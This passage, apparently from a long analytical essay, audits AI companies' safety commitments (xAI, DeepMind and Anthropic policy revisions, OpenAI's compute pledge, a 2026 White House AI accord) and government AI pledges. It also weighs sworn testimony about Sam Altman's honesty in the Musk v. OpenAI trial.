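These marks are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best existing answer to every criterion. That is three times the median of 18 percent, so most companies could promise a good deal more just by copying what others have already promised.

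Some of the gaps would make a broken promise almost impossible to detect. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that figure, nobody can show that the company has exceeded its own limit. No company scored above 50 percent for having a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which leaves it free to do nothing. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

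The ranking is less reliable than these details. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers conduct as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the researchers disclose. Their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, so a company can score well even if it sets its danger threshold too high for any model to reach, or doesn't follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which labs usually describe a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

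### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues found that two companies changed theirs during the evaluation. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 said what the company "would" do, but in the final version of August, much of that had become what it "may" do. The draft promised that outside teams would test xAI's safeguards, while the final version only allowed for sharing documents with them. xAI also removed the draft's specific danger thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the one for cyberattacks. This sequence does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but someone who read only the August version would not know they had existed.

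Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One of its thresholds had described a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version still referred to a substantial acceleration from historical rates but dropped the number and the dates. It also let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may simplify a public document while becoming stricter in private. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

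Anthropic gave up a more important promise and explained why. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company set capability levels, each with safeguards that it had to put in place first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pause if it could not do so in time. The policy's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was a little less direct: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

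Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, but none formed. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider that competition had increased and the sector still lacked effective regulation. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. TIME reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company led the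 race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, though the argument about careless rivals is serious, and few people think a pause by one lab would stop the others. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that when safety promises depend on competitors' conduct, each lab can lower its standards because the others have, and standards can fall across the industry without any lab breaking its own policy.

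Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never committed itself as firmly as people thought. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving personal views points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the opposite impression. The policy's text supports the defence, since Stelling and colleagues found a clause in the 2025 version under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the danger. They scored that version's pledge to halt development at 50 percent, the same as OpenAI's, Meta's and xAI's.

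An auditor should therefore record the pause pledge as withdrawn rather than broken, unless evidence emerges that Anthropic had already reached the point where the old policy required a pause. The company deserves some credit for candour. In an updated version of their evaluation, Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes at other labs. Still, readers should assume that Anthropic will keep its remaining voluntary promises only while rivals do something similar, and it would be naive to expect better of companies that have never discussed the matter. A lab can still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in September.

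The timing of smaller revisions also matters. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop certain sophisticated insiders. After version 3.0, Anthropic changed the policy again on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and it publishes a marked-up comparison for each of those updates. A claim that a lab "has promised" something should therefore specify the version.

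### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Compute means processing power, a lab's scarcest and most expensive resource. OpenAI made the promise when it launched the Superalignment team, a new research group to be led by two senior scientists, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

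This promise is harder to check than it seems, even though it contains a number. The 20 percent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and labs have bought far more since. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 2,000 over the four years (both figures are invented). Keeping the promise would take 20 units, or 1 percent of the total. OpenAI also set no yearly minimum, so it could use most of that compute in the final year and still be on schedule.

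In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

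That summer a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. Altman described it as at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. Neither statement came with supporting figures. This version is more generous because it is no longer limited to the compute secured by July 2023, but it is also looser, since "safety" covers far more than the problem the company named in 2023 and could include training a chatbot to refuse rude requests.

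Whether OpenAI has kept the promise is unproven so far, though testimony about the first ten months counts against the company. The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its total compute for each year, the share that went to safety research and its definition of that research, and by letting an outside auditor check all of this. Leaders who had kept such an expensive promise would have good reason to show it.

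### The Accord as a live test

The Accord gives outsiders a rare chance to write down their questions before the deadlines pass. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it for their companies, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks for four layers of control:

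- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

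The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores all four steps. Trump called it morally binding, and its text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

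The September text had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after officials met the companies, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, attending in its place. The wording in the table comes from a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Promise | Verb | Deadline | Question for each company | How testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
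| Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | Who is the auditor, and when did it sign the contract? | High |
| Form an internal team | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | Who leads the team, and is it new? | Medium: the company could rename an existing team |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | Where is the announcement? | High for the announcement, low for its quality |
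| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" | 31 January 2027 | What do the standards require? | Low: nobody has said what the minimum is |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | "will aim" | 31 January 2027 | Did it meet, and who sat on it? | Medium: the meeting leaves a record, but missing the date breaks nothing |

"Committed" is the strongest of the three verbs and "will aim" the weakest, but "committed" is used for the vaguest promise. A company that writes its own minimum standards can hardly fall short of them. "Agreed" is used for the promise about an auditor, which is the easiest to check. That verb is Reuters's own, while the other two come from quoted White House passages. Anyone checking these promises should therefore look first at what the company promised to do, then at the deadline, and last at the verb.

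The wording of the commitments has also changed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that in September the signatories declared they "are committed to doing this" about all four layers, including the board committee. Nine weeks later, they said they would "aim" to have the committee meet. The change may only reflect caution about a new date, but both versions are worth recording.

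Wang and colleagues recommended that the next voluntary commitments be precise, suit each company's business and let the public verify them. The December dates make the Accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, but it sets the same terms for Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, as for OpenAI. Neither the Accord nor the December announcement requires a company to publish its auditor's name or findings, so readers can get answers to the questions in the table only if the company is willing to give them.

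Some signatories may be able to comply with the Accord without changing much. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, though only of whether it had followed its procedures. Recording what each company had in place before 29 September would show how much the Accord added.

As of early December, all five promises are "not yet due". If a company won't name its auditor in January, the right entry is "unproven". If it does name one, it has kept an easy promise, because large companies routinely hire auditors and the auditor may depend on the client for future work. Publishing a report that criticised the company's controls, or delaying a model because of such a report, would be much stronger evidence.

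## Checking what governments promised against what they did

The five-step audit works on governments as well as on labs, but a government's failure to keep a promise is harder to interpret. A chief executive can usually make a company do what he or she promised, while a president depends on dozens of agencies and a party leader depends on parliament. A promise may fail because the leader never meant it, because somebody blocked it, or because officials lacked the staff to carry it out. Only the first reason involves dishonesty, so an auditor needs to know why a promise failed as well as whether it did.

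### How often parties keep election pledges

In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) tested that skepticism against more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries.

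The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later establish whether the promised thing had happened. A soft phrase such as "we favor" qualified if it clearly backed one specific action, but "We support fair treatment for all" did not, however firmly a party put it. The researchers then searched laws, decrees, budgets and other records, and in most countries scored each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. When seven of them independently scored the same 40 pledges, any two agreed 93 percent of the time on average. Agreement was lower on what counted as a pledge, averaging 74 percent in a test on part of a Canadian manifesto.

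Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. In the United States, the president's party at least partly fulfilled over 60 percent. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties overall had at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of theirs (5,044 of 8,547).

The share of pledges a party fulfils depends heavily on whether it has to share power. British parties, which governed alone with a majority in all five cases studied, at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges. In Sweden, parties governing alone without a majority reached 87 percent, while a majority coalition reached 68. Across all the countries, parties that governed alone without a majority did no worse than those that had one. A Canadian minority government reached 72 percent even though it lasted little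 more than a year. Coalition partners have to bargain with each other over the whole programme, so a pledge dropped by one of them is weaker evidence of bad faith than a pledge dropped by a party governing alone.

Governing parties kept 89 percent of their promises to leave something as it was, compared with 59 percent of all their promises. Without the promises to leave things as they were, the overall rate falls to 56 percent. A leader who promises to leave AI companies alone has therefore made a promise that is easier to keep than a promise of new rules.

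These figures are a useful starting estimate before considering evidence about the particular leader. They slightly overstate how well pledges are kept, because they count half-kept pledges as successes and give trivial pledges the same weight as vital ones. They also describe parties, and a party may keep most of its pledges while its leader drops the one an observer cares about.

### Whether agencies carry out their orders

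Once a government has adopted a policy, officials still have to carry it out. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked whether American agencies had done what three laws on AI required of them: Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, his 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI within the government, and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020.

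They listed every instruction in the three texts, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", and found 45 that were past their deadline or had no deadline. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for proof that agencies had carried out each one. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a text was ambiguous, and they counted late work as done, including a report on cloud computing that came out about 16 months late.

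| Law | Duties | Done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI leadership (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order on trustworthy AI (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The counts in this table come from the study's detailed appendix. The main text lists 11 duties as done, although 27 percent of 45 is about 12, and the summary table swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings.

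Deadlines helped surprisingly little. Across all three laws, agencies had carried out 7 of the 26 duties with a deadline and 5 of the 19 without one, which are almost identical rates. Deadlines appeared to help modestly in the two orders, where agencies had carried out 7 of 22 duties with a deadline and 4 of 17 without, but agencies had carried out none of the four duties with a deadline in the Act. The Act, a statute, also had the worst record of the three, so legal force alone did not get the work done.

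Some of the documents that agencies completed were of little use. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, five did, and the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. Agencies also had to list their own uses of AI, but 23 of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use it had published no list. The Department of Homeland Security's list left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, even though that agency has a public website about it.

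Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Neither order made clear which agencies it covered. The researchers also don't rule out that agencies put less effort into policies they expect a new president to drop. Trump signed the 2020 order in December, after he had lost the election. If that explanation is right, an order signed late in a term is less likely to be carried out, even if the president is sincere.

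Outside attention may prompt agencies to comply. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list or an explanation. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that only five had supplied comprehensive information. In September 2024, it reported that agencies had carried out all 13 of the management and staffing duties it examined from President Biden's order on AI. Those were a small selection of the order's duties, but the result suggests that agencies can meet deadlines while the White House is still pressing them.

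Stanford researchers returned to the subject in January 2025. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Stanford HAI, 2025) examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans, as Biden's policy required. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how the government works, commissioned the audit, according to FedScoop. Trump revoked Biden's order the same month.

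### Broken promises and changed policies

That revocation raises a problem that audits of companies seldom face. Voters are entitled to elect a government that will undo the last one's work, so an auditor shouldn't call every abandoned policy a broken promise. A fair rule is to score a promise as broken only if the people who made it failed to keep it while they still had the power to. If a successor lawfully ends it after an election, the auditor should record it as "replaced" and hold the successor responsible for the decision.

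In October 2023, Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about their work and share the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

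The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so revoking it counts as a kept pledge under Thomson and colleagues' method. The pledge was also very easy to keep, because it took only one signature. Biden's promise was replaced, though he can be faulted for relying on an executive order, which a successor could cancel in a day. His defenders would answer that Congress was not going to pass a law.

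Some of the substance survived, because in April 2025 Trump's budget office told agencies to keep their chief AI officers and their lists of AI uses. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 made American dominance in AI the policy and gave his staff 180 days to produce an action plan, according to Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The plan came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

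The British Labour Party's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A month later, after Labour had won a large majority, the King's Speech said only that the government would seek to establish the appropriate legislation. By early December 2026, Britain still had no such law. The same manifesto sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament made a crime in 2025. An auditor who scored the sentence as a single pledge would have to call it half kept, which would hide that the promised regulation of powerful models is still missing.

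Labour set no date and can govern until the summer of 2029, so the pledge is unfulfilled but not yet broken. Labour does not share power, so the usual excuse for delay is weak. An observer in July 2024 could reasonably have started from the 86 percent rate for British governments. If half of the pledges such governments eventually keep were already law by this stage (an invented figure), the lack of a law would lower the estimated chance that Labour keeps this pledge to about 75 percent. Each further year without a bill should lower it more.

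**Europe's high-risk duties.** The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required companies to meet strict rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or judging who gets credit, from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law delayed this to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and the Commission argued that companies could not comply properly without those standards. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

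Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission both when it proposed the original Act and when it proposed the delay, so the change belongs on her record as well as that of the new Parliament elected in between. It resembles Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, because in both cases the people who made the promise withdrew it before it fell due and gave their reasons. But the Union needed public votes to change its promise, while a lab can edit a web page overnight. Even so, a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will have less protection because of the 16-month delay.

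Trump signed his order on voluntary review of new models on 2 June 2026, after postponing it in May. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. Trump had adopted that approach earlier in the same term, so he was changing his own policy.

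A change of mind can be a good sign, since a leader who ignored new risks for the sake of consistency would be worse. Crowell & Moring thought Trump was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. But the firm adds that the administration apparently reversed direction in September, when it endorsed self-policing through the Accord, so anyone relying on the current policy has reason to allow for another change.

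Some of the order's instructions are so vague that almost any action would satisfy them. For example, it tells the Secretary of War to take "appropriate and expeditious action" within 30 days to prioritize defending his department's computer systems, according to the text on the White House website. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes an instruction that is much easier to check, which is to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, also within 30 days. The Treasury was to lead the clearinghouse, which would find flaws and coordinate repairs. An auditor should ask whether it existed on 2 July, who belonged to it and what it had fixed.

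The order also gave the Treasury and the security agencies 60 days, until 1 August, for their work on frontier models. The government finished its testing framework in August, so it met the deadline only if it finished on the first day of the month, and it did not publish the framework. The government can consider a task complete while the companies' customers and the public have nothing to examine.

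The June order's central promise was that review would be voluntary. Later that month, the government issued its order against Anthropic and made its request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Neither action broke the promise as worded, because the order against Anthropic relied on a different law and OpenAI received only a request. But a company that has just watched a competitor switch off its best models may not feel free to refuse a request. The best entry for this promise is "kept in its wording", with the two episodes listed beside it as contrary evidence, as an auditor would list a leak about a lab's rushed safety tests.

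### Two recent deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a federal definition of the new term.

The order gave Kratsios until 28 November to submit proposed legislative language and assess whether it should change the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. He could do that in a private memo, so the lack of a public definition of super intelligence after that date would not show that he had failed to do it. The order also already has a working definition, because it applies the new name to everything the law now calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the legal definition stays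 as it is until Congress changes it.

On the day of the deadline, Trump did write about the term. He criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial" and announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that the White House and the Commission gave no immediate details of that plan. Neither report mentions a proposal from Kratsios, so the right score is "unproven". His office could settle the matter by giving the date he submitted the text. This is only a small test of diligence, since a new name for the same technology makes nobody safer.

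The other deadline, 1 February 2027, matters more. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who are to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring name four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They are supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

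The public record of that work so far mostly concerns the companies. After the 3 December meeting that set the Accord's dates, according to The Jerusalem Post, the White House said that officials and the companies had repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the codes that protect data. That may well be true, but when officials give a reassurance jointly with the companies they are supposed to watch, their agreement adds little unless they also publish the evidence.

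The report is "not yet due", so we can decide now which questions to ask of it. Did the leaders finish it by 1 February? Can the public read it? Does it list whom they consulted, and do those people agree that the leaders listened? Finishing a report takes little effort, and the action plan of 2025 suggests that this administration can produce one roughly on time. We would learn far more if the four officials recommended something the president had resisted, such as binding rules, or criticised the government's own handling of the summer's incidents.

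### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The labs could show that they had kept a little over half of their 2023 commitments to the White House. Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges, and Lawrence and colleagues could verify that agencies had carried out 27 percent of their duties. These figures don't establish that politicians are slightly more reliable than executives, or that civil servants are much less reliable than both.

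One reason is that the researchers treated missing evidence differently. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero when they found no public proof, while Lawrence and colleagues had a separate category for duties whose status they could not establish. If an auditor leaves out the duties in that category, agencies carried out 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Agencies can therefore score far below the companies or above them, depending on whether the auditor counts those duties. Thomson and colleagues also counted partly kept pledges as successes.

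The promises also differ in difficulty. Suppose a lab and a government are equally reliable, and each keeps 90 percent of its easy promises and 40 percent of its hard ones. If eight of the lab's ten promises are easy, it will score 80 percent on average. If only three of the government's ten are easy, it will score 55 percent. The 25-point gap would come entirely from the mix of easy and hard promises. For the same reason, a government that makes ambitious promises could score lower than an equally reliable one that makes easier promises.

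Differences in clarity and legal force also make it harder to compare the companies with the agencies. The companies drafted their commitments with the White House and could keep the wording loose, while the agencies had to follow instructions written by others. Missing a deadline or task is a more serious failure for the agencies because their duties were law and the companies' commitments were voluntary. But a company that keeps a promise nobody could enforce gives better evidence of good faith than an agency that obeys an order.

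Comparing similar promises one pair at a time is safer. Two promises due in the coming weeks make a good pair. The Accord's signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the Super Intelligence Force is to finish its report by 1 February. Both promises have dates, cost little and depend mainly on the people who made them, and neither clearly gives the public a right to read what the auditors or officials find. If one side publishes its findings and the other does not, that difference will be better evidence than any gap between percentages.

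## Weighing what insiders, rivals and the public say about a leader

An audit of promises covers what leaders do in public, but much of what matters happens in private, such as what a chief executive tells the board about a safety test or what an official tells a senator about a secret programme. Outsiders usually learn about these conversations from people who took part in them. They often have something to gain from their account, and secrecy agreements keep some of the best-informed silent.

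### What makes a witness worth believing

Courts have had to decide whom to believe for centuries, and an outsider can borrow most of their questions.

The first consideration is how close an account is to the events. Someone who heard a leader make a false statement is a better witness than someone who heard about it from a colleague, since details change with each retelling. A note written the same evening is also better evidence than a memory recalled three years later.

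People who testify against their own interest deserve more attention than people who testify in line with it, because self-interested testimony is easier to predict. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a rival would accuse 90 percent of dishonest leaders of lying, but also 60 percent of honest ones. The rival's accusation multiplies the odds that the leader is dishonest by only 1.5. If a shareholder whose fortune depends on the leader would accuse 40 percent of dishonest leaders and 5 percent of honest ones, the same accusation from the shareholder multiplies the odds by 8.

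Sworn testimony deserves somewhat more weight than unsworn statements, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine the witness. But perjury is rarely prosecuted, and a witness can be sincerely mistaken. Lawyers also choose the questions, so testimony may leave out facts that neither side wanted raised.

Documents from the time are usually better evidence than what insiders, rivals or the public say about a leader. Messages can prove that a leader gave two colleagues opposite answers on the same day. But someone chose which messages to show, and screenshots rarely include what was said by phone beforehand.

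The last step is to find out where each witness got the information. People skip this step most often, and it can change the answer the most.

### How eight witnesses can shrink to two

In an invented example, an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Eight former colleagues then accuse the leader of lying, and each accusation doubles the odds of dishonesty. If the eight are independent, the odds become:

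2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 to 1

If eight people tell the same story about a leader, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them learned it independently. Say the odds that the story is true start at 1 to 1 and each independent account doubles them. Eight independent accounts raise the odds to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent. But if six of the eight know only what the other two told them, they would repeat the story whether or not it was true. Their accounts add nothing, so the odds are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

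The difference matters more to an observer who began with a good opinion of the leader. Someone who started at 10 to 1 in favour of honesty would be 96 percent sure the leader was dishonest after hearing eight independent witnesses, but only 29 percent sure after hearing two.

Real witnesses usually fall in between, because people who pass on a story often have some experience of their own. If each of the six adds a small observation that multiplies the odds by 1.1, they rise from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to secondhand praise.

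### Sam Altman and his former colleagues

Sam Altman's honesty has been the subject of more sworn testimony than any other AI executive's. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within a week. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. When the case reached a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers made Altman's truthfulness a central theme.

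Elon Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Sam Altman misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Four of them were OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Local News Matters, 2026). Altman told the court he disagreed with their assessments.

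Much of the case against Altman goes back to a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the board's three independent directors in 2023. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to spending about a year collecting the evidence.

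Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, and a forum user posted part of the record as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever said he had got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. When asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, Sutskever replied that it hadn't occurred to him.

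One of the most serious accusations has the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether an OpenAI lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought a new model needed to go through the company's safety board. He did not check with Kwon, and by 2025 he had realised he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the safety review. He concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

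At the trial, Musk's side called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how a nonprofit's board should respond to such conduct. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked him to assume the accusation was true. Schizer said that no board could accept the conduct, but because he was working from that assumption, his answer is not evidence that the accusation was true. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case.

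Some of the testimony is first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman also told people conflicting things and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause.

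A memo that Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022 also came out at the trial. She wrote it before the attempt to remove him and before the lawsuit, so neither could have influenced her. In the published passages, she complains of panic, chaos and a lack of focus. These complaints support the view that Altman was a difficult manager, but not that he was dishonest.

### How many sources there really were

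Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever brought his concerns to the directors (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). So Murati's screenshots reached Sutskever, and his memo reached Toner and McCauley. Treating all four as independent witnesses to the memo's contents would count Murati's evidence up to four times.

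But the directors had also dealt with Altman themselves. Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but whether anyone told the board about the launch is a narrow factual question that old emails could settle.

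The four witnesses whom Local News Matters names, together with others who knew Altman well, had quite different reasons to be harsh or kind:

| Witness | What they saw for themselves | Reason to be harsh on Altman | Reason to be kind to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Worked with Altman as co-founder and director | Had considered removing him for at least a year; founded another AI company | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
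| Murati | Worked under Altman | Founded another AI company | None obvious; she had wanted him to stay |
| Toner and McCauley | Depended on his reports to the board | Lost their seats when he returned | None obvious |
| Musk | Founded OpenAI with him; left in 2018 | Owns a competitor; was suing him | None obvious |
| Joshua Achiam | Works at OpenAI | None obvious | Altman runs his employer |
| Bret Taylor | Has chaired the board under which Altman returned | None obvious | Would share the blame if Altman proved dishonest |

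Sutskever's evidence stands out in this table because he confirmed what he had written even though he had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI's chief executive in open court. He valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had been waiting for a moment when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which suggests that he had made up his mind before the directors asked him for evidence.

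Sutskever and Toner were hardly a faction, either. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. When people who distrust each other reach the same view of a third person, they are less likely to have agreed on it in advance.

A careful observer might count three partly separate sources: Murati, Sutskever on his own dealings with Altman, and the directors on what Altman told them. That is far fewer than eight, but all three were well placed and spoke under oath. Their accounts are stronger evidence that Altman's colleagues could not always rely on his word than that any one story in the memo is true.

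### Sutskever's change of course

Altman's defenders can point out that a few days after voting to dismiss him, his main accuser, Sutskever, said he regretted his part in it and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. The vast majority of OpenAI's staff signed too.

Sutskever told the court that he had changed course to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That would be a reason to reinstate Altman even if the accusations against him were true, and Sutskever never testified that they were false. He did say the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Murati similarly feared that OpenAI would fall apart, so she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation.

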